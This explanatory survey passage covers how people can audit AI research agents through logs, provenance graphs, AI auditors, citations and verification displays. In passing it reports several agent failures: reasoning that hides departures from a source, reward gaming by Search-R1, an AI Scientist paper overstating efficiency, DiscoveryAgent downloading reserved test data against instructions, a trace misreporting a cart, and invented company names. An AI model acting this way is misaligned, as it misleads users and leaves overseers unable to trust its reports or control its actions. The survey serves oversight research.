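When a model overrides a source, its reasoning may not mention it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of models that were supposed to follow a source. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it, which gives a user a reason she could dispute. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure, so a user would have no explanation to dispute.

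### Testing a reason by changing the facts

Song and colleagues' shopping experiment with equal listed prices also tests the stated reason that the favoured shop is usually cheap. If that were the whole reason, the preference should have disappeared. Tulu-3-8B chose the favoured shop 59% of the time instead of 88%, so an assumption about price could explain most of its preference. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop 94% of the time, down from 96%, so the same assumption would explain little of its preference.

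Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, have automated this kind of test. An investigating agent looks for odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and reruns the model to see which edits change the behaviour. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the investigator renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

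A developer could test the note about the Finnish trial by editing the page to say that the homes were well insulated, then running the agent many times with each version. If the agent omitted both versions equally often, insulation probably wasn't the deciding reason. One of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $1 to $2, but testing a research agent would cost more because each run involves many searches. The user can't easily run this test because she can't edit the pages that a commercial agent finds.

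Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompts that weren't used in training, but training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. So an agent might learn to answer "Would you have cited this trial if the homes had been insulated?" more reliably than "Why didn't you cite this trial?"

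### Does a search agent's reasoning match its searches?

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared what small open search agents wrote with what they searched for and read. The researchers used a judge model to assess whether each query followed from the reasoning before it, and whether the reasoning after each search properly used the results. They also checked whether the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. The table gives the results for questions that require combining facts from several documents.

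| Agent | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 82% | 56% | 77% |
| ReSearch | 81% | 59% | 91% |
| DeSA-7B | 26% | 16% | 49% |

For Search-R1 and ReSearch, the agent's reasoning is a fairly good guide to what it will search for next, but a much worse guide to how it judged the documents it found. One version of Search-R1 often went straight from a set of documents to the next query without commenting on them. In those cases, a user reading its reasoning could not tell whether it had accepted what the documents said or even considered it.

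Developers can train agents to do better on this test. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded Search-R1 for using its results, the share of reasoning that used them rose from 61% to 70% across seven sets of questions, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. They introduced the reward gradually because applying it from the start raised the share of reasoning that used results to 77%, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. The researchers think the model had learned to game the reward. Rewarding agents for convincing accounts could make their accounts more convincing without improving their research.

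These scores also measure only how well one text matches another, not whether the agent used a source to reach its answer. An agent can summarize a page accurately in its reasoning and still answer from memory, or attach a matching citation to a claim it has already written.

### What a log can settle

How far a log can help depends on what the agent has claimed:

| What the agent might write | How someone could check it |
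|---|---|
| "I searched for Finnish field trials." | Look for the query in the log |
| "I read the trial in full." | Check how much of its text reached the model |
| "The homes were poorly insulated." | Read the trial |
| "I left it out because of the insulation." | Change that detail and rerun the agent |

As with citations, the log can sometimes disprove the agent's stated reason for a choice, but it can't prove it. For example, if the agent says it left out a trial because of its description of the homes' insulation, but the log shows that no text about the insulation reached the model, that can't have been the reason.

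Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which a complete record of actions wasn't enough. The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, but the system's paper claimed "improved training efficiency". Outside evaluators could see what the system had run, but they spent hours working out how it had reached that claim.

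Developers can log more than an agent's actions. In their experiments on evidence selection, Xiao and colleagues also recorded how likely the agent was to pick each document. A system with several agents can keep the notes they pass to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of a report with the plan, the subagents' research notes and a list of verified web addresses. They can notice when the writer misread a note, but they can't tell whether a note misstates its source because they don't open the web pages.

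### Making each claim auditable

Rasheed and colleagues propose claim-level auditability as a standard for research agents. A system meets the standard if independent reviewers can check whether a claim is correct with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the report, its cited sources and a structured record of provenance. It fails if reviewers have to repeat the research or reconstruct the reasoning from logs.

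The definition doesn't specify how to compare the two kinds of effort. If an agent writes a report in ten minutes, a homeowner might spend half an hour checking it, which is still far less time than she would have needed to do the research. The system fails if the standard compares her checking time with the agent's writing time, but it may pass if the standard compares it with the time the research would have taken her. The first comparison also makes the standard harder to meet whenever agents get faster.

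The provenance record is a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. Some points are sources, stored with an address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval. Others are steps of reasoning or claims in the report. Each link records whether one point supports, contradicts, refines or is required for another, and supporting links also have a strength from 0 to 1. A reader can follow the links from a claim back to the passages behind it. She could also ask the software which sources contradict the claim, which she couldn't learn from a list of page visits.

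The standard has four measures. Suppose a short heat pump report makes these three claims:

| Claim | Cited sources | Expert's checking time |
|---|---|---|
| A heat pump gives three units of heat per unit of electricity | Field trial (supports), brochure (supports) | 2 minutes |
| Heat pumps lower bills in cold regions | Field trial (doesn't support), brochure (supports) | 10 minutes |
| Installation takes about three days | None | 9 minutes |

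The field trial doesn't support the second claim because it found savings only in well-insulated houses. The agent also retrieved the Finnish trial, in which bills rose. That contradicts the brochure, but the report doesn't mention it. If the record contains the reasoning steps for the first two claims, the report scores as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete trail back to their sources | 2/3, or 67% |
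| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 3/4, or 75% |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the system reports | 0/1, or 0% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 7 minutes |

Contradiction transparency adds the most to ordinary citation checks because it includes sources that the agent retrieved but didn't cite. But it can't penalize an agent for conflicts the agent never found. If the agent had searched only in English and missed the Finnish trial, it would have had no conflict to report.

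Rasheed and colleagues propose the standard but don't test it experimentally. Their illustration, a report with three claims, is unclear. They give it a soundness score of 0.25, which they explain in one place as one valid citation out of four and in another as one traceable claim out of four. Soundness scores would also depend on the checker, since automatic checkers often disagree. To avoid timing experts, they suggest estimating audit effort from the number of steps and sources behind a claim, but they offer no evidence that this predicts how much time people need.

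Critics also object that building and checking such graphs would be slow and expensive. Rasheed and colleagues answer that finding errors late costs more. That is plausible for a medical review, but less so for a homeowner's question about installation times.

A more basic difficulty is that the model would probably write the graph's reasoning steps itself. A reader can check a link between a claim and a passage by reading both. But a step recording that the agent preferred one trial because it was larger is still a self-report, and it could be wrong in the same ways as any other. The graph is therefore better suited to showing what supports a claim than why the agent made it.

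Some of these ideas already exist in working systems. *VeriTrace*, for example, rates its sources and records where they disagree. Its developers warn that this can't fully prevent citations from drifting from what their sources say, or early search results from biasing the report.

### Can another program do the audit?

Few users will read a log of eighty searches, so a second AI system might read it for them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built AI auditors for an agent that analyses scientific data. DiscoveryAgent saves each request, result and version of its code as a checkpoint. The auditors can search these checkpoints, answer questions about them and rerun analyses.

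To test the auditors, the researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's research and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked an auditor to find the altered claims and measured its success with an F1 score, which is high only if the auditor finds most of the altered claims and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 out of 1. When it saw only the report, without the record of the research, it scored 0.268, because it couldn't tell which claims were false by judging how plausible they sounded.

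The organization of the record also mattered. Auditors scored lower on the records of two other systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one case, an altered report claimed that 58.7% of the data included a certain measurement, when the true figure was 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed the error because the main summary didn't give the true figure and only pointed to the file that did.

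This test was easier than a real audit. The researchers changed the claims after the research had finished, so the correct figure was usually somewhere in the record. If an agent misjudges a trial or never finds it, the record may not contain a correct version to compare with.

Also, half of the claims in this test were false. An auditor that caught 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of true ones would get the same score. If only 50 of 1,000 claims were false, that auditor would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 33 true ones, so roughly four in ten of its warnings would be mistaken.

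The auditors did catch DiscoveryAgent breaking its instructions, though, by downloading the data reserved for its final test. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round of the research, and the researchers resumed from an earlier checkpoint with stricter controls. In a small trial, human reviewers who had an audit agent also found more of the inserted errors. When one reviewer pointed to evidence against one of the audit agent's warnings, the agent withdrew the warning.

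Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got much worse results from an automated judge. When simple matching rules couldn't decide whether the log supported a claim in a coding agent's messages, they used a language model. They then checked 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They found 63 unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. It had rejected only 7 of the 36 they found supported, so its errors mostly favoured the agent.

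The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were false. Their finding that messages mention about one action in eleven is more reliable, because a lenient judge would overcount the actions mentioned.

The two studies used different tasks and records, so they can't show exactly why one auditor did so much better. Part of the reason may be the kind of claim each auditor checked. An auditor can look up an altered percentage in a well-organized record, but to reject "all tests pass" it has to notice that a test run is missing. Research agents make both kinds of claim. An auditor can look up the figure in "bills fell by 12%", but to check "no trials contradict this finding" it has to notice which searches the agent never made.

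A user can't assume a report is safe just because a second program approved it. She can ask the auditor for the log entry or passage behind each verdict and read it herself. A developer could also insert known errors into copies of finished reports, as Queen and colleagues did, and publish how many of them the auditor caught and how many correct claims it wrongly flagged.

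## Do people check sources, and how do citations change their trust?

Most of the checks described so far depend on someone opening a source. The homeowner could compare the report's claim about electricity prices with the price table in a minute or two, but she may not, and the link may still affect how much she trusts the claim. A citation can give a claim authority by making it look researched. It can also let the reader check whether the cited page supports the claim.

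An experiment should be able to distinguish these two effects. If links are only a sign of authority, they should raise trust in both right and wrong answers, and a broken link should raise it as much as a working one. If people use links to check answers, links should lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

### How often people look

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students seldom looked at the references, even when judging accuracy. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references.

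The sample is tiny, but larger experiments also found that people rarely clicked links. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) quotes a finding that Google users click fewer links when a results page has an AI summary. Not checking can be reasonable when a slightly wrong answer would do little harm, as with one of the students' questions, why leaves change colour in the fall.

### Trust in links that few people open

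In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations led some people to pages that Google had returned for the text of the answer, and others to pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. The software added the links after the chatbot had answered, so none of them showed a source the chatbot had used.

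Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. People could see a page's address by hovering over the citation number, but they did so for only 10% of the answers that had citations. Still, 42% of the people who saw citations hovered at least once. Seeing one unrelated address may have made a person doubt later answers too, which would explain why random citations raised trust less even though people checked so few.

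People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may not have caused the lower ratings, since someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check it. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So an irrelevant citation seems to stop raising trust once someone checks it, but people checked too few answers to rule out that it modestly lowers trust.

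Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine queries, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and three similar qualities, which the researchers averaged into a trust score from 1 to 7. Different groups saw the same text with different additions:

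| Addition to the AI answer | Change in trust score |
|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 |
| Percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 (no clear effect) |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 (no clear effect) |
| Highlighting of well and poorly supported statements | −0.16 |

The helpfulness result combines two opposite effects, because low percentages produced scores 0.21 points lower than high percentages did. Highlighting lowered trust most when it marked only the poorly supported statements. Links had a small effect, raising the average trust score by about 0.09 points. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

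Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. The trust score fell by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance, and given the margin of error, a bad link probably didn't cancel the whole gain from having links. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

This may not be a pure effect of authority, though it looks like one. The answer's other links still worked, so a person who opened one of those would have found nothing wrong. The experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer just as much if all its links were bad.

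### When the answer itself is wrong

A trust rating doesn't show whether someone would act on an answer, so researchers also measure reliance. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer to every question and was wrong on half of them. The suggestion appeared either alone or with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere. The linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, so participants could use them to spot a wrong answer.

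The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong. All figures are percentages.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

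Without explanations or links, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as expected if people use them to check. But participants with links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and their accuracy was barely above 50%.

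Participants opened a link in 22 to 28% of the tasks that offered any. Those clicks alone could account for the 10-point fall in agreement with wrong answers. If links had no effect on people who didn't click, those people would still have agreed 78% of the time, and the 28% who clicked must have agreed about 42% of the time. That is plausible for people who had opened a page that contradicted Theta. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which discusses this experiment, checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the answer but didn't eliminate overreliance.

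People also took the links as a sign of authority. On a 7-point scale, they rated the justification for a wrong answer at 2.81 when it came alone and 3.90 when it came with links, although the links didn't support it.

The last row matters most for research agents, because a research report is mostly explanation. When wrong answers came with an explanation, adding links reduced agreement by only 6 points, to about the level for wrong answers with neither an explanation nor links.

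People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one such explanation, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

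### Where the links appear

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested whether a better layout would lead people to use sources more. They had 394 Americans research a disputed question with a chatbot, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The other four saw the title, website and a snippet of each source, but in different places:

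| Layout | Where the source details appear | Hovers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button at the start of the answer | 3.8 |
| Hover card | In a box that opens over the citation | 5.2 |
| Footer | In a list below the answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentences that cite them | 24.0 |

Visible cards got about five times as many hovers, but a pointer can cross a large card by accident as the user scrolls. People averaged less than one click in every layout, from 0.32 with the hover card to 0.85 with the collapsible list. A preview may therefore have satisfied people who would otherwise have opened the page.

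Layout had little effect on how credible or satisfying people found the chatbot. The sidebar shifted opinions more than the other layouts did, and people who had it moved further towards agreeing with the proposal they had researched than people who saw no sources. This evidence is weak, because it comes from one of 12 comparisons on knowledge, interest and opinion, and the estimate seems to apply to conversations with few citations.

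The result also doesn't show whether the sidebar persuaded people with evidence or only with the appearance of it. People may have learned from the snippets without opening any sources. A later experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (2026), examines how source displays affect the evidence people use in their writing.

### Checking somewhere else

Low click rates may make people look more trusting than they are, because people can check an answer without using its links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use any website or AI system and recorded the web addresses they visited. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions while seeing a chatbot's suggestions, which were wrong half the time.

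Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary pages that people visited, so an experiment that counted only clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of these visits. Most people went to a search engine instead, which the experiment made easy with a "Web Search" button. This resembles the first step of the fact-checkers' lateral reading.

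Even so, people kept accepting wrong answers. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check ordinary websites and less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. People were no more likely to check a wrong suggestion than a right one. A friendly style with emojis made people agree with wrong suggestions more often.

The number of ordinary websites people visited had no clear relation to their accuracy. Yazan and colleagues think many people stopped once they found one page that agreed with the chatbot. This was easy to do because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. For a question about plant diversity, even a Wikipedia article supported the chatbot's wrong answer. People who consulted other AI systems were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways. People willing to install a tracking extension may also be unusual.

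### Labels and warnings

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested source labels that led to no actual source. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep. Half of the participants also saw labels such as "authoritative source A", along with a message that the answer might be incomplete and that they should check it elsewhere.

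The additions raised people's stated intention to verify the answer from 4.41 to 4.72 on a 7-point scale, but hardly changed their intention to rely on it. The only behaviour measured was opening an optional panel of source information, which 42% of people did with the additions and 27% did without them. That difference could be due to chance, and people could open the panel without checking anything.

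Trust in the answers fell slightly. If the labels worked as a sign of authority, the warning must have outweighed them, but the researchers always showed the two together, so they can't separate their effects. Other evidence suggests that warnings alone do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising.

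### Authority or checking?

Blanchard and colleagues argue that links reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, but not Li and Aral's finding that people trusted answers with bad links as much as answers with good ones. The two experiments tested different faults, though. Kim and colleagues attached good links to wrong answers, so anyone who opened a link could discover the error. Li and Aral attached a bad link without changing the answer's text, so even people who noticed that the link was bad had no new reason to think the answer was false.

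The participants also had different reasons to check sources. One group had to choose an answer that was either right or wrong, while the other only had to give an opinion of a text. A homeowner about to spend thousands on a heat pump has a stronger reason to check than either group.

The distinction between authority and checking therefore explains much of the evidence, but not all of it. Snippets and visible web addresses let people partly judge a source without opening it. People also use cues unrelated to sources. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants chose the more trustworthy of two answers. Explanations, including ones that showed the sources, guided them towards the better answer, but clear writing, practical advice and what they already knew also influenced their choice.

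None of these experiments isolated a fault that Onweller and colleagues often found in cited reports. In these cases, the link works and the page is on the right subject, but the page lacks the specific fact. The experiments also used short answers, whereas a research report may have dozens of links. Displays built for finding errors might help more than plain links.

### Can a few careful readers protect the rest?

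Perhaps it doesn't matter that most people never open a source. Few readers of a newspaper or an encyclopedia check its facts, but those who do can report errors, and everyone benefits from the corrections. A writer who knows somebody might check also has a reason to be careful.

Occasional checking by readers works well when many people read the same text. Suppose 1,000 people read one report with a faulty citation, and each has a 1% chance of checking it and noticing the fault. Somebody will almost certainly find it, and a correction would reach all of them. But if an agent writes each person a separate report with a different faulty citation, about 10 people will find theirs, and those discoveries won't help the other roughly 990. Research agents are closer to the second case, since even repeated runs of the same request can cite very different pages.

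The few users who check sources carefully can still help if developers collect their complaints. One user's faulty citation may look like an accident, but a developer with a thousand complaints could see that an agent regularly confuses two heat pump models or misreads price tables, and then fix the cause for everyone.

That depends on people finding the faults. In the experiment with tracked browsing, even the people who checked every question seldom used the chatbot's links, so they could have found a wrong answer without noticing a bad citation. Audits of many reports would find more of these faults, but the homeowner couldn't learn from them whether the one link her decision depends on is sound.

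## Which displays help people find an agent's errors?

Few people click plain links, and those who do must find any errors themselves. Researchers have therefore designed displays that make checking easier, such as summaries of the agent's steps, passages from its sources and warnings about doubtful figures. Besides helping people judge when to rely on the agent, a display may save them time or make them more confident, but that confidence is harmful if they have missed an error.

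### Reading the agent's steps

Agents often show their trace as a list of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines the trace in Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. The trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

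In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

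The trace itself could be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it showed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed it. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and some ignored warning signs. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

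- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with phrases that opened highlighted screenshots.
- The specification listed what must be true for the answer to be correct, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. For a heat pump report, a requirement might be "the trial measured real homes" and an assumption might be "the house is well insulated".

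Participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
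| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because each display came with its own three tasks.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a sensible plan can fail at a single step. An agent might search for heat pump trials, read the best ones and average the savings, as a careful person would, but copy one figure from the wrong column. The flowchart's box for reading that trial would look normal.

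The presence of evidence misled people in much the same way. Some participants saw a screenshot for every requirement they could think of and concluded that the answer was right. Others didn't open all the screenshots, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

Hiding the agent's process isn't a good solution either. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some also found the checklist hard to connect to what the agent had done. Seeing the process can also reveal an error. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, which the task required.

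The researchers therefore linked the specification to the full trace for their third study. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the answer was unknown. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

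| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants accepted two more correct answers. They didn't catch more errors, and they were more confident about the errors they missed. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, since its margin of error includes zero.

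The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. A product that built its checklist the same way would repeat the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Many used a browser to do the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in ordinary use.

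### Restoring the pages the agent used

A display can also leave out most of the trace and let the user work directly with the rest. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 runs of web agents and labelled every step that a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The average run had 12 steps and five pages, but only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages were needed. The others included home pages, failed actions and abandoned searches.

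Their system, HANSEL, finds the useful pages and restores them:

1. It converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the page address.
2. A language model reads the question, the answer and this list, then selects the pages that the answer relied on and the relevant details on each page.
3. The software opens each page in a live browser window and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters, so that the page returns to the state the agent saw.
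4. It highlights the selected details in red.

An ordinary link often opens a page without the agent's settings, such as location and filters, but HANSEL keeps them. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A HANSEL user could see the wrong location and correct it on the page to get the right list, without reapplying the student filter or price sorting. A homeowner could do the same if her agent compared electricity tariffs for the wrong region.

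The human annotators had also chosen about 80% of the pages HANSEL selected, and HANSEL found 86% of the annotators' pages. The pages are live, so they may also have changed since the agent's visit.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for half of their eight tasks and a display with ordinary source links for the other half. Both displays included the full list of steps. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks, and participants had to submit the correct answer, so noticing an error wasn't enough. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with links. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% with links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

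The gain in speed was clearer. On tasks they got right, participants took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with links. Their confidence also rose, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, although some had only checked that the agent took the expected steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may trust the selected evidence too much.

Both this experiment and Microsoft's third study are too small to show whether the displays improve accuracy. If every judgment were independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 15 percentage points for HANSEL and 17 for the Microsoft interface, so either display could help considerably or not at all. Both studies also used questions with a known answer, such as a price. A report on heat pumps may be wrong because it states a conclusion too broadly, and a user couldn't discover that from any single restored page. Participants knew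 they were there to check the answers, so they probably tried harder than they would at home.

For research reports, HANSEL's selection can also hide sources the agent failed to open, because the researchers told the language model to drop abandoned plans and blocked pages. Dropping them makes a price easier to check, but if the agent had tried to open the Finnish trial, met a login page and moved on, the user wouldn't see that. The 25% figure counts the steps behind the answer, and the other 75% may include a step that could show the answer is wrong.

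Users can sometimes learn from a lack of evidence. When asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a Philadelphia museum, one agent noted that it was answering from "domain knowledge" and relied on no web page. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, so the user would know to check it elsewhere.

### Source text or an explanation?

Users might save more time if the display took them straight to a passage, or if a model explained why the answer was right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared both options with giving users the full source. They asked 162 Americans to check AI answers to questions about three popular articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

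One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last column of the table is estimated from the accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Support | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 72% | about 74% |
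| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 65% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 87% | about 41% |

The most important result is that people with explanations came closer than the other groups to accepting every answer, and they missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy does not show this, because it did not differ clearly between the groups, and someone who accepted every answer would still have been right 70% of the time. Explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the source text.

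The test was unfair to the explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed the model to justify the answer, and it only sometimes flagged a wrong one. The result is therefore better evidence about an agent that justifies its own answers than about an independent auditor. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might work better.

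The three paragraphs saved time without such a loss, but people who saw them accepted only about 84% of the right answers, compared with 91% for the full article. This may be because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. People with the full text were the most accurate when an answer drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal, though their lead over the paragraph group could be due to chance. For a research report, a sensible display would open the relevant passage first and keep the whole page one click away.

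The display should also name the passage's source. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants said they used the evidence more than any other information on the screen. But the evidence came without source names, and some people took statistics as a sign of credibility. People who do that could also trust a brochure because it is full of figures.

### Marking doubtful figures

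A display can also show people where to look for errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length. In their first experiment, with 90 people, those who used a language model took about half as long as those who used an ordinary search engine. But on a question the model tended to get wrong, only 47% of the language model users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

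In the second experiment, 120 people, split into three groups, used a language model. For two of the groups, the software marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One of those groups also saw the more probable measurements marked in green. On the difficult question, accuracy was 26% without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both.

The colours worked because they led people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who first asked the model for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with 5 of 24 on an easier one. Only 2 of the 19 without colours did so on either task.

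This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the difficult question, so the red marks tended to fall on real errors, and a second query usually corrected them. On the open web, a second search might return the same false figure.

The probabilities also measure how likely the model is to produce the next piece of text, not how reliable a source is. A model could copy a false claim about savings from a brochure with a probability near 100%, and the display would mark it green. The tool in the experiment showed no sources, and people who saw the colours were more likely to complain about that.

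A long report could contain dozens of marks, so users would need to know which to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that ranks doubtful passages, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do about it. In a study, 18 participants checked text more efficiently with this system than with plain confidence marks, and divided their effort better among the passages. The homeowner would probably find "check whether this saving applies to uninsulated houses" more useful than a red number.

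### Tracing a claim and redirecting the search

All these displays help only once the agent has an answer. Pan and colleagues built InterDeepResearch so that users could also correct an agent while it works. Eight frequent users of research agents had told the team that existing products did not let them redirect the agent and made it tedious to find the evidence for a conclusion.

InterDeepResearch has three linked views: a running account of the agent's work, a graph of which steps depend on which, and cards with the text that each step produced. When the user selects a statement and clicks "Trace", another agent follows the evidence for it back through the graph, step by step, to the original page. Like other automatic checkers, this agent can misjudge whether a passage supports a claim.

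The user can also stop the agent and give it new instructions. In an example from the paper, a user looking for the founders of a group of start-ups notices a series of "file not found" errors. She opens the list of companies and discovers that the agent has invented some of the names, so she stops it and tells it to follow the list. With an ordinary research agent, she might have learned of the mistake only from the finished report.

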